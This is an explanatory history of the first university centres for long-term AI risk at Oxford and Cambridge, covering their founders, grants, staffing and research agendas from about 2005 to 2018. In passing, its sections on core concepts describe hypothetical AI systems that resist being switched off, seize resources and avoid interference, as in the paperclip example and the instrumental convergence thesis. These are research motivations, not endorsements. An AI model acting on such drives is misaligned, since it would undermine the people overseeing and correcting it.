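# The first academic centres for AI safety and long-term AI: Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, 2015–2017 and after

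## University research on AI risk before 2015

Between 2015 and 2017, research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) gained funded places at three universities. The University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in August 2016, and the University of Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) that October. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which dates from 2012, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, also grew in these years. Before 2015, FHI accounted for nearly all academic work on the subject. It relied on short grants, and for some years it earned part of its funding by producing papers on other subjects.

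### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that kills everyone would be an example, but not one that kills a tenth of humanity and from which the rest recover. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, especially as they become more capable. For example, researchers study how to build a machine that lets its operators switch it off partway through a task.

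Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, including what they failed to specify. The standard example comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI. A factory owner gives an AI system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the system converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a short review by an American charity evaluator, stresses that the danger in such stories comes from the system pursuing exactly the flawed goal its makers gave it, not from misunderstanding that goal.

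Field-building is the work of creating a research field, including its posts, students, meetings, journals and agendas. In 2008, for example, FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks for people who had studied large disasters in separate disciplines, with AI as one of several topics. FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), treats the conference as a milestone. The report is also the fullest account of the institute's finances, though Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006, describes it as neither unbiased nor complete.

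### How a university research centre works

A university research centre is seldom a separate legal entity. A department or faculty, called the host faculty, employs its staff and administers its money. One senior academic, the principal investigator, applies for that money and is responsible for how the group spends it. Most of it comes from outside the university as fixed-term grants. Much of each grant pays for postdoctoral researchers, who have finished a doctorate and whose contracts usually end when the grant does. The university also charges overheads, an addition to the direct costs that pays for the building, the accounts office and the library. Some charities will not pay overheads in full, and the university must then cover the difference, so the host faculty does not always welcome a new grant.

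A lecturer appointed to a permanent post at thirty-five may draw a salary for thirty years, which no three-year grant can guarantee. Universities pay for such posts chiefly out of teaching income or an endowment, a capital sum whose yearly return covers the salary. FHI had no students and no endowment of its own. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its researchers had no duty to teach and worked on temporary contracts.

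Sandberg sees an advantage in FHI's contracts of two or three years. Because it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. But academics from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels, so candidates had to seem like sensible choices to them too.

### A three-year project

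The first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, he worried that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about big questions. In 2005 he gave Oxford its largest donation up to then. Ough puts it at over £70 million, while Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gives $100 million, or £66 million.

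The gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* (2005) gave its income as £3 million a year, a plausible return on a capital of that size. It described the School as a hub, made up of a director, a small staff and some fellows, with research institutes as changeable spokes. All but one of the institutes received three years' funding based on a project outline. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Ideas into action*, the School took this approach because grant-makers struggled to support work that crossed disciplines. It would act as a "kickstarter", and successful programmes would then find their own funders.

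Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and put his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. According to institute lore, he sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, though Ough found the details hazy twenty years later. A small portion of the gift went to FHI, enough to pay a few people for three years. FHI's job within the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues, while the other institutes worked on more specific ones.

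Bostrom hired three researchers. At his interview in a room of the philosophy faculty, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the assessors and mentioned that he could design websites.

### Paying its way

FHI stayed at three salaried researchers and a director for its first few years. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and Sandberg writes that FHI began with none of these. Its members therefore felt they had to write "academically legible" papers, meaning papers the university would recognise as scholarship.

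Human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic selection to improve the abilities of healthy people, met that need. Bioethicists were actively debating it, and the European Union was willing to fund it. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study that ran from 2006 to 2008. Oxford's share was cognitive enhancement, which FHI investigated with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, based in the same office building. The staff meant to produce the promised "deliverables" while also using the grant's support to work on the questions they cared about most. By Sandberg's count, they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007.

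Bostrom and Sandberg were interested in the ethics of enhancement for its own sake, so the enhancement work was more than camouflage. Both had belonged to an online community of transhumanists, people enthusiastic about radically improving human biology. But FHI's focus suffered. Sandberg quotes a commenter who complained that, without private money, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and did less relevant work as a result. The commenter feared that private donors would then take the less relevant work as a reason not to give.

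Sandberg's report gives these sums for the years up to 2016:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

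He rounds the shares to 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The breakdown omits the European money behind ENHANCE, so the true total was somewhat higher. The listed sums come to a little over £4 million across eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year.

Amlin, like the EU, funded research on a specific subject. Insurers all relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe, and the company wanted to know whether that shared dependence could set off a wider collapse, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. FHI and Amlin had developed a scoring system for this kind of risk by 2015. FHI was still taking on adjacent work to cover salaries, as it had in the enhancement years. Sandberg thinks the Amlin research was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, and the institute later handed it on to another Oxford institute.

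### The turn to AI, 2009–2013

FHI's members had discussed risks from AI from the beginning, but AI was not yet a core part of their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. Its chapter on AI grew into a long research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and also wrote its own papers.

Much of the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous depends on two claims from this period. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable machine could aim at calculating the digits of pi as easily as at human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with quite different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference, because these help with nearly any task. Together,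 the two claims imply that a machine can be dangerous without malice, because people may stand in its way or be made of something it can use. Bostrom published on both in 2012, and Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, defended the first in a 2013 paper.

In its review, GiveWell pointed out a gap in the reasoning, which applies only to systems that work as agents, predicting the consequences of possible actions, scoring them and choosing the best. Well before anyone builds such agents, engineers might build very capable tools that work differently, and that would change the problem for anyone who wanted to prepare. GiveWell also thought it highly uncertain how fast a machine would go from below human ability to far above it. It still judged the risk plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to favour preparing.

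FHI tested these ideas on outsiders through conferences. The Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 was its first meeting explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, which he had just co-founded, and the organisers circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. FHI held the second in December 2012 alongside a research conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), which let it reach engineers who were sceptical of these ideas or indifferent to them. In September 2013 it hosted a third meeting in Oxford, on the philosophy and theory of AI. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the keynote.

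It also began to survey experts on when they expected machines to match people. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Many respondents gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist within ten years. GiveWell cites this figure but declines to vouch for it. Sandberg summarised this line of work as showing that the experts agreed on very little.

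In *FHI postdoc at Oxford*, Yudkowsky (2009) shared a notice with readers of the web forum LessWrong for a single fellowship in "interdisciplinary science or philosophy". The Martin School's second large grant, for a programme on the impacts of future technology, funded two fellowships at once, and *Future of Humanity Institute hiring postdocs from philosophy, math, CS* advertised one of them for computer science, cognitive science or mathematics. FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as its first technical AI safety researchers, and the dates suggest that the new programme was connected to these appointments. The programme also produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which became far better known than anything FHI had then published on AI safety.

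### Effective altruism as a source of money

Donors in the effective altruism movement needed little persuading. Effective altruism is both a movement and a field of research that looks for how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and tries to put the findings into practice. It took shape in Oxford around Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and William MacAskill. Ord had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly can lose 99% of the good a gift might have done.

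The same way of thinking quickly leads to concern about existential risk. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that the future could hold so much worthwhile life that lowering the chance of extinction matters more than hastening progress. People who accept this conclusion will look for large risks that few others are working on. The argument depends on adding up value across everyone who might ever live, so people who reject that step can reject the conclusion.

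GiveWell gives only two reasons for its interest in AI: the high stakes and its impression that philanthropists were paying little attention. It also acknowledged the main objection, that if the largest risks were decades away, later researchers would understand them better and might make the early work redundant. It replied that a mature field takes years to build and that some of the risks could come sooner. GiveWell's sister project Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later became the largest funder of both FHI and CHAI. Before 2015 the effective altruism movement's interest had brought in little money, since all of FHI's private donors, including those outside the movement, supplied about a fifth of its income.

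### Academic posts in 2014

In April 2014 FHI had a yearly budget of about £700,000, according to notes by Open Philanthropy (2014). That paid for nine researchers, two project managers and one administrator. The researchers' topics ranged from insurance to the search for extraterrestrial life.

Almost all other work on AI safety took place outside universities, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that FHI and MIRI together spent $1.75 million on the subject in 2014. That is less than their combined budgets, probably because the estimate counts only the share of FHI's work that concerned AI. It also leaves out computer scientists who, for other reasons, studied related problems such as proving that a program meets its specification. CSER existed, but GiveWell could not find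 a budget for it even in August 2015.

A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) called research on controlling superintelligent machines a "tiny but burgeoning field" and wanted to recruit able people before the problem took clear shape. The contributor thought the field most needed talent in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The answer appeared in January 2015, just as researchers gathered in Puerto Rico for the meeting that accompanied an open letter on AI research priorities. FHI's work on AI in 2014 was mostly strategy, with a little technical research, and its two known technical hires, Armstrong and Dewey, held their posts in a faculty of philosophy.

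## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012–2017

CSER had founders, a website and a distinguished advisory board for about three years before its first postdoctoral researcher started work in September 2015. The founders were prominent enough to get the centre into the news at once, but raising the money for a research team took them until 2015.

### Three founders

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped create the internet telephone service Skype. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the centre, Price said instead that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, thought the AI accident more likely. Price was startled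 that someone so successful in the computer industry took the risk seriously, according to Hebden (2015) in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*.

Price, by then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, spoke to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. He had campaigned for nuclear disarmament as a student and had long pressed Cambridge to take up large policy questions. He and Price invited Tallinn to give a public lecture so that the three could meet, and when they did, they agreed to found a centre. The lecture was probably *The intelligence stairway*, which Tallinn gave on 1 February 2012 for the university's Centre for Science and Policy.

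The founders first used the name "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk", which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's 2012 description of their plan. Price dates CSER itself from the launch of its website that June. At an anniversary panel held by CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled that the three founders had somewhat different visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would make the subject more influential in the world, and one for in-depth academic research. He also recalled that in 2011 the field lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation. Cambridge's name could immediately help with the reputation.

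### The announcement of November 2012

The university announced a proposal for a new centre on 25 November 2012. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, also called the centre "proposed". The centre had no premises or long-term funding.

Most of the announcement concerned artificial general intelligence. Price and Tallinn argued that human brains show ordinary matter can think in a space the size of a skull. They concluded that thought requires a limited amount of complexity, which computers might reach as they grew more complex every year. A computer that could write programs as well as people do might then improve its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Price compared humans after such an explosion to gorillas, which are dying out because people control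 their habitat, not because people hate them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from complexity to thought. Building faster and larger computers does not by itself provide a method for making a machine intelligent, and the brain shows only that some method exists. Price and Tallinn admitted that their projections were uncertain and treated the uncertainty as a reason for research. But uncertainty alone is not enough, since people can be uncertain about any number of far-fetched dangers and no university can study them all. Part of Price's answer was that serious researchers will avoid a real risk if it sounds like science fiction, which makes it more dangerous. He thought Cambridge could give such questions "academic respectability".

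The founders also recruited well-known advisers, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Price told Hebden that they did this to counter any impression of "flakiness".

### Raising the money

After the announcement, Price asked FHI in Oxford to join him in applying for grants. FHI gave the new centre high priority, and the grants would also pay for joint work by researchers at the two institutes. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it together.

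The application passed the first two rounds of assessment, and CSER expected to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded. CSER later told its supporters that the Council had ranked the proposal highly but rejected it in the final round. The applicants had requested a large sum for a subject outside any traditional discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also ranked highly but failed. CSER fell nearly a year and a half behind its original plan.

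Tallinn's money kept the project going in the meantime. On its fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, the University of Cambridge credits his donation with setting up the centre but gives no amount. The gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time spent on grant applications. Two more donors then added to it: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and gave to causes that effective altruists favoured, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. CSER did not publish the size of their gifts either.

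In 2013 CSER also found a host within the university, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which gave it administrative support. This made CSER official but brought no research budget. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the manager the founders had borrowed from FHI, told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university would simply pay for a centre with famous founders.

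The largest early grant came from a private foundation. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records an award of $2,744,668 for a project of that name, running from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as its director. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae*, which dates from about 2015, gives the value of this and CSER's other grants in pounds:

| Project | Amount |
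|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risks | £1.8 million |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million, from several sources |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million |
| A research centre for AI policy, shared with Oxford | £1 million |

Templeton's grant alone was worth about £600,000 a year, while FHI's recorded income had averaged less than £400,000 a year over its first decade. CSER therefore began its research with more money than FHI had at the same stage, though all of it was for a fixed term.

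### One manager at two universities

Ó hÉigeartaigh trained as a geneticist and finished a doctorate on genome evolution in 2012. He joined Oxford in September 2011 to manage the Martin School's programme on future technology, which FHI ran, and in September 2013 he became FHI's senior academic manager, in effect its deputy director. He became CSER's executive director in October 2014 but kept his Oxford post until April 2015.

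He had worked for both institutes for longer than those seven months. Hebden writes that CSER brought him in as early as November 2012, and in 2013 he became its acting manager. In exchange for part of his time, FHI received some of Tallinn's gift, which it used to hire part-time staff to take over some of his duties. This suited CSER, which needed an experienced fundraiser before it could afford researchers.

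According to his curriculum vitae, Ó hÉigeartaigh increased FHI's full-time staff from 5 to 16 between 2011 and 2015 and more than doubled its budget. He also led successful applications worth over £6 million after January 2013. These figures are his own, but FHI had 12 staff by April 2014, which fits the growth he describes.

Until the autumn of 2015 CSER mostly organised meetings, advised officials and wrote applications. The German government's scientific attaché approached it in October 2013, and they held a meeting on existential risk in September 2014. CSER also helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference on AI in January 2015. Its manager knew both Oxford and Cambridge, which made it a natural place to draft proposals for projects larger than CSER itself. According to CRASSH, in 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop both the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint project with Oxford,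 and CFI, which won £10 million over ten years.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price divided the work of running CSER. Price, the academic director, split his time equally between the centre and the philosophy faculty. He directed the Templeton project, and Ó hÉigeartaigh shared responsibility for the grant as a co-investigator.

### The first researchers

CSER advertised its first research posts on 22 March 2015, offering up to four on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (CSER, 2015). PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral researcher* describes this as a two-year project. CSER had some projects ready, but applicants could also propose their own.

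This openness made it hard to supervise new postdoctoral researchers, who normally work under a senior academic in the same field. A small centre covering everything from viruses to AI could not supply one for each of them, so CSER planned to find supervisors elsewhere in Cambridge or abroad, case by case. Price expected the researchers to publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines, where their papers would draw the attention of colleagues who had never considered existential risk. Publishing there would also protect their careers if CSER's money ran out.

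CSER made three appointments, which Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in *New positions and recent hires at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, who worked on logic and the theory of rational decisions, came from Columbia University in October. Bonnie Wintle, from an Australian centre for biosecurity research, was due in February 2016 to work on detecting new risks early.

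With the Templeton money secured, CSER advertised four more posts that October. This time it specified the work in advance, with three posts for particular research projects and a fourth for a manager to coordinate them and help raise funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the lack of such a manager the centre's biggest bottleneck. He hoped to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers within a year. The centre's submission to REF, the national assessment of British university research, lists Catherine Rhodes as starting in January 2016, Simon Beard in April, Adrian Currie in June and Haydn Belfield in January 2017. The full-time team later reached fourteen, according to CSER's *About us*.

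Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and another early recruit, remembered her first week as awkward because magazine articles about "supermen saving the world" and a list of top ten risks had just appeared. They were less careful than the discussions she heard inside the centre, and she worried that other academics would dismiss CSER as doom-mongering or a vanity project.

The Templeton grant was due to end in September 2018, so the centre again had to look for money. It secured a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts from other donors, to cover 2019 to 2024. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes described this as the end of CSER's time as a "start-up".

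### Why AI was one subject among several

Price and Tallinn had come together over AI, but Hebden credits Rees with widening the centre's scope to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). CSER came to study biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and general methods for managing extreme technological risk.

The centre paid less attention to asteroids and volcanoes. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that natural disasters large enough to threaten humanity are very rare, whereas human power over the planet was growing quickly. He described nuclear war and climate change as existing threats. He called AI "something of an x factor" because the systems of the time could not cause a global catastrophe but those built 20 to 50 years later might. His view supported studying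 AI early, but not spending the whole budget on it.

The case for studying such different dangers in one centre is that they have features in common. An engineered pandemic and an uncontrollable AI system would both be unprecedented, so nobody can work out their likelihood by counting past cases. Both might also harm people not yet born, who have no say in present decisions. *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* presents the benefit of studying them together as a hypothesis. One objection is that a small centre covering four areas may have little to teach the specialists in any of them. CSER's researchers once had this doubt about climate change, a huge established field in which few of them worked. By 2021 they thought their work on subjects such as responsible investment had answered it.

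The first projects concentrated on methods that could apply to several dangers. Dasgupta advised one on cost-benefit analysis, in which economists add up the expected gains and losses of a policy. Economists usually discount future losses, giving them less weight the later they occur. At a rate of 3% a year, a loss 200 years from now counts for less than one three-hundredth of the same loss today, so extinction in the distant future adds almost nothing to the total. Tiny probabilities raise a different problem. A one-in-a-million chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, but people disagree about whether a government should spend as much to prevent it as to prevent 7,000 certain deaths. The project was to develop a form of cost-benefit analysis that could handle both problems.

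In March 2015, CSER held a public debate about experiments that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to learn how the virus might begin to spread between people. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, combined the small chance of an accidental release with the enormous death toll that could follow. He concluded that each laboratory doing this work for a year was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He later told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written the original study, replied that governments needed the results to judge whether to spend millions on preparing for a natural pandemic. Lipsitch's figure did not include the harm of lacking that information.

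Another project, under the zoologist William Sutherland, studied horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. Conservationists already used the technique, and CSER wanted to know how well it would work for extreme technological risks. A third project, on responsible innovation, examined how engineers and scientists could become more alert to risk without slowing useful work. A fourth tested the idea that scientific culture is poorly suited to extreme risks. Scientists normally wait for strong evidence before accepting a claim. This is sensible when a false alarm is the worse mistake, but it can be disastrous when the claim concerns extinction.

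Of the first three recruits, only Liu had a project that CSER tied to AI from the start. He was to work on problems in decision theory that bear on advanced AI, and to connect MIRI's researchers in California with academics who had relevant skills. Larger sums for AI came through separate grants, beginning with CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), which it shared with FHI.

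## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute expands, 2014–2018

FHI had 12 staff in April 2014 and about 40 at its peak, which Sandberg places in the years just before the pandemic. He attributes the rise in funding to the success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book, and that in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

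Most of FHI's new money came late in this period. Its yearly budget rose from about £700,000 in 2014 to only about £1 million in early 2017. The Oxford Martin School, its founding funder, stopped funding it in 2015, according to the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered FHI up to £13.4 million over three years, which per year was more than four times its early 2017 budget.

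### Who paid, and for what

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $227,212 | Owain Evans's research on inferring human values |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $119,670 | Owen Cotton-Barratt's research on priorities in AI safety |
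| August 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | A better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | £88,922 | A senior post in biosecurity |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | General support, mostly for reserves |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434 over three years | Named programmes, with part of the money conditional on hiring |

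Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit. FLI organised the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 and published the accompanying open letter. When Musk saw how many leading AI researchers had signed the letter, he pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams applied. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 of them were to share about $7 million for up to three years.

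Sandberg's total of $1.8 million for FHI researchers agrees with FLI's figures. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists $1,500,000 for the shared centre, and the grants in the matching profiles, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* and *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, bring the total to $1,846,882. Not all of this money was for FHI alone. Cambridge had a part in the centre, Evans (2020) names Andreas Stuhlmüller as a partner in his grant, and Cotton-Barratt was also research director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford.

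The European Research Council had rejected FHI and CSER's joint 2013 application. Bostrom applied again in its 2014 competition, on a narrower question, and won €2 million, as the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced. He set out to challenge the precautionary principle, which advises against pursuing a possibly catastrophic technology until scientists have settled how dangerous it is. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, gives two objections to the principle. Finding out how dangerous something is can itself be dangerous, as with the bird flu experiments that CSER debated in March 2015. The principle also ignores moral uncertainty, such as how much people owe to future generations, though many decisions depend more on that than on unanswered scientific questions.

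Bostrom proposed to test a replacement on geoengineering, biotechnology and machine intelligence. The subject was broad enough to support much of what FHI already wanted to do. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* credits the project with a long report on advanced AI by the engineer Eric Drexler and with material for Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. By then information hazards, meaning knowledge that can do harm if it spreads, had replaced geoengineering as a case study. Unlike the earlier European funding for human enhancement, the grant gave FHI public money for its central subject.

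Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came with the fewest conditions. The funder explains in *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) that FHI planned to use £1 million to raise its reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. With a reserve of this size, FHI could offer someone a post before it heard whether a grant application had succeeded, and could keep paying researchers between grants. FHI said that it would now depend less on large academic grants. An earlier award paid for Piers Millett, who had spent more than a decade working with the Biological Weapons Convention.

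Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as "generous and unrestricted", but this fits the 2017 grant better than the 2018 one. According to Open Philanthropy's record of the 2018 grant, *Future of Humanity Institute*, the money was limited to risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and macrostrategy, FHI's name for the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. FHI was free to choose its work within these subjects, and the largest parts of the grant were for a training programme, biosecurity researchers and work on AI governance.

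The headline figure was also a maximum. FHI initially received a commitment of £6 million, and further money depended on whether it could recruit. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, or roughly £9 million, when it last updated the figure in January 2021. The donation was still the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, though much of it remained unspent.

### From philosophy to computer science

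The Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety was the first of the new AI units. It was named after a technology investor, as was at least one research post. The University of Oxford's *Owain Evans* gives his title as Alexander Tamas Research Scientist in Artificial Intelligence. Evans had earlier held a fellowship named after Amlin, the insurer that sponsored FHI. His two titles reflect the change in FHI's funding, from posts that depended on a neighbouring subject to posts for AI safety itself.

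Sandberg says FHI moved into technical work because its researchers found it interesting and because many people who built AI systems doubted that AI safety involved any real science. An engineer who accepted Bostrom's argument that a machine might pursue the wrong goal still would not know what to change in the program. FHI's members therefore began to attend and publish at AI conferences, where specialists decide which papers to accept.

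Evans's project turned one of the philosophical worries into a problem of this kind. Economists and computer scientists already had algorithms that inferred people's preferences from their choices, but these assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. On this assumption, a driver who takes a slow route because she does not know a faster one would seem to prefer the slow route, and someone who puts off a tax return until the last night would seem to prefer doing it in a rush. Evans wanted algorithms that allowed for such mistakes and impulses, and he planned to compare their results with people's own accounts of their preferences. He also planned to study whether a machine could learn all of human values this way.

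Cotton-Barratt's grant was for research on the timing of AI safety work. He thought that superintelligent machines were probably many years away and that they would not use the designs of 2015, so fixes for current systems might be useless by then. This favoured building up general skills in AI safety. But later decades would have more researchers, who could still take up the long-term problems, whereas nobody could go back and do the near-term work. Cotton-Barratt proposed to combine these considerations in a mathematical model, with estimates of when such machines might arrive, and to use it to advise funders.

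By spring 2017, Evans led a machine learning team that took interns. Ough counts FHI's researchers among the first to study alignment through experiments as well as theory. Open Philanthropy at the time welcomed the recent hires with a background in machine learning, but still thought FHI's technical skill "somewhat limited", which could hurt the institute's credibility or lead it to miss important points.

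### A centre shared with Cambridge

The largest of FLI's 2015 grants paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which opened in 2016. Bostrom was its director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who by then managed CSER, was its joint leader, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) put the grant at £1 million for the two universities together. It also claimed that the money would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI. FHI had employed nine researchers on all its subjects the year before, so the claim is mainly evidence of how small the field was.

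The case for the centre rested on a comparison with nuclear weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants argued that governments had often made policy for powerful technologies only after people had built them, and that this had created catastrophic risks. They argued that safety measures for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to begin well before anyone could build it. They feared both the technology itself and "bad actors", including irresponsible governments.

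They promised to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies before the technology existed. Testing was the hardest part, because nobody in 2015 could try out a rule for superintelligent machines the way a government can try out a speed limit on one road and count the accidents. Researchers could only reason about such a rule or compare it with what had happened with earlier technologies.

Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, advertised three posts at the centre that December:

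- **AI safety.** This researcher would work on the control problem, the question of how people can keep control of a machine more capable than they are. FHI wanted a strong background in machine learning or mathematics and would accept people who had never worked on safety.
- **AI policy.** This researcher would assess the social and economic effects of future technologies and compare possible responses. Suitable backgrounds included economics and political science.
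- **AI strategy.** This researcher would judge which undeveloped technologies were plausible and how they might affect the course of AI. FHI did not specify a discipline.

FHI advertised a fourth post at the same time, for the European project on precaution. FHI was willing to train a safety researcher from scratch, which made sense because very few people had yet done safety research at a university.

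### The Governance of AI Program

Sandberg attributes the turn to governance to the limits of any technical solution. Even if researchers found a reliable way to control a powerful AI system, a company racing its competitors might leave the method out to save time or money, and a government might use a perfectly obedient system to oppress its citizens. Better computer science would not prevent either outcome, because both would depend on laws, commercial incentives and relations between states.

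According to Sandberg, governance joined safety as a main subject once this had become clear, but the grants suggest that the two overlapped more. FLI's 2015 funding was for policy from the outset, and two of the three posts at the shared centre concerned policy or strategy. In early 2017 FHI already listed "AI strategy" among its four research themes, alongside macrostrategy, AI safety and biosecurity, and defined it as the study of how geopolitics and governing institutions would affect advanced AI. But Open Philanthropy noted that FHI had little experience of policy analysis, and the work did not yet have its own leader.

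Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to fill that gap and set up the Governance of AI Program. Part of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy's 2017 general grant, and the 2018 award included money to attract and keep its staff. Although FHI had begun as a philosopher's project in a philosophy faculty, this programme on politics and institutions became its largest team before leaving the university in 2021.

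### Relations with AI companies

FHI's first dealings with AI companies were meetings. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at FHI's 2011 conference and visited the institute again in the mid-2010s. FHI's staff also took part in FLI's conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The Puerto Rico conference came out of the same effort as the open letter, which DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed.

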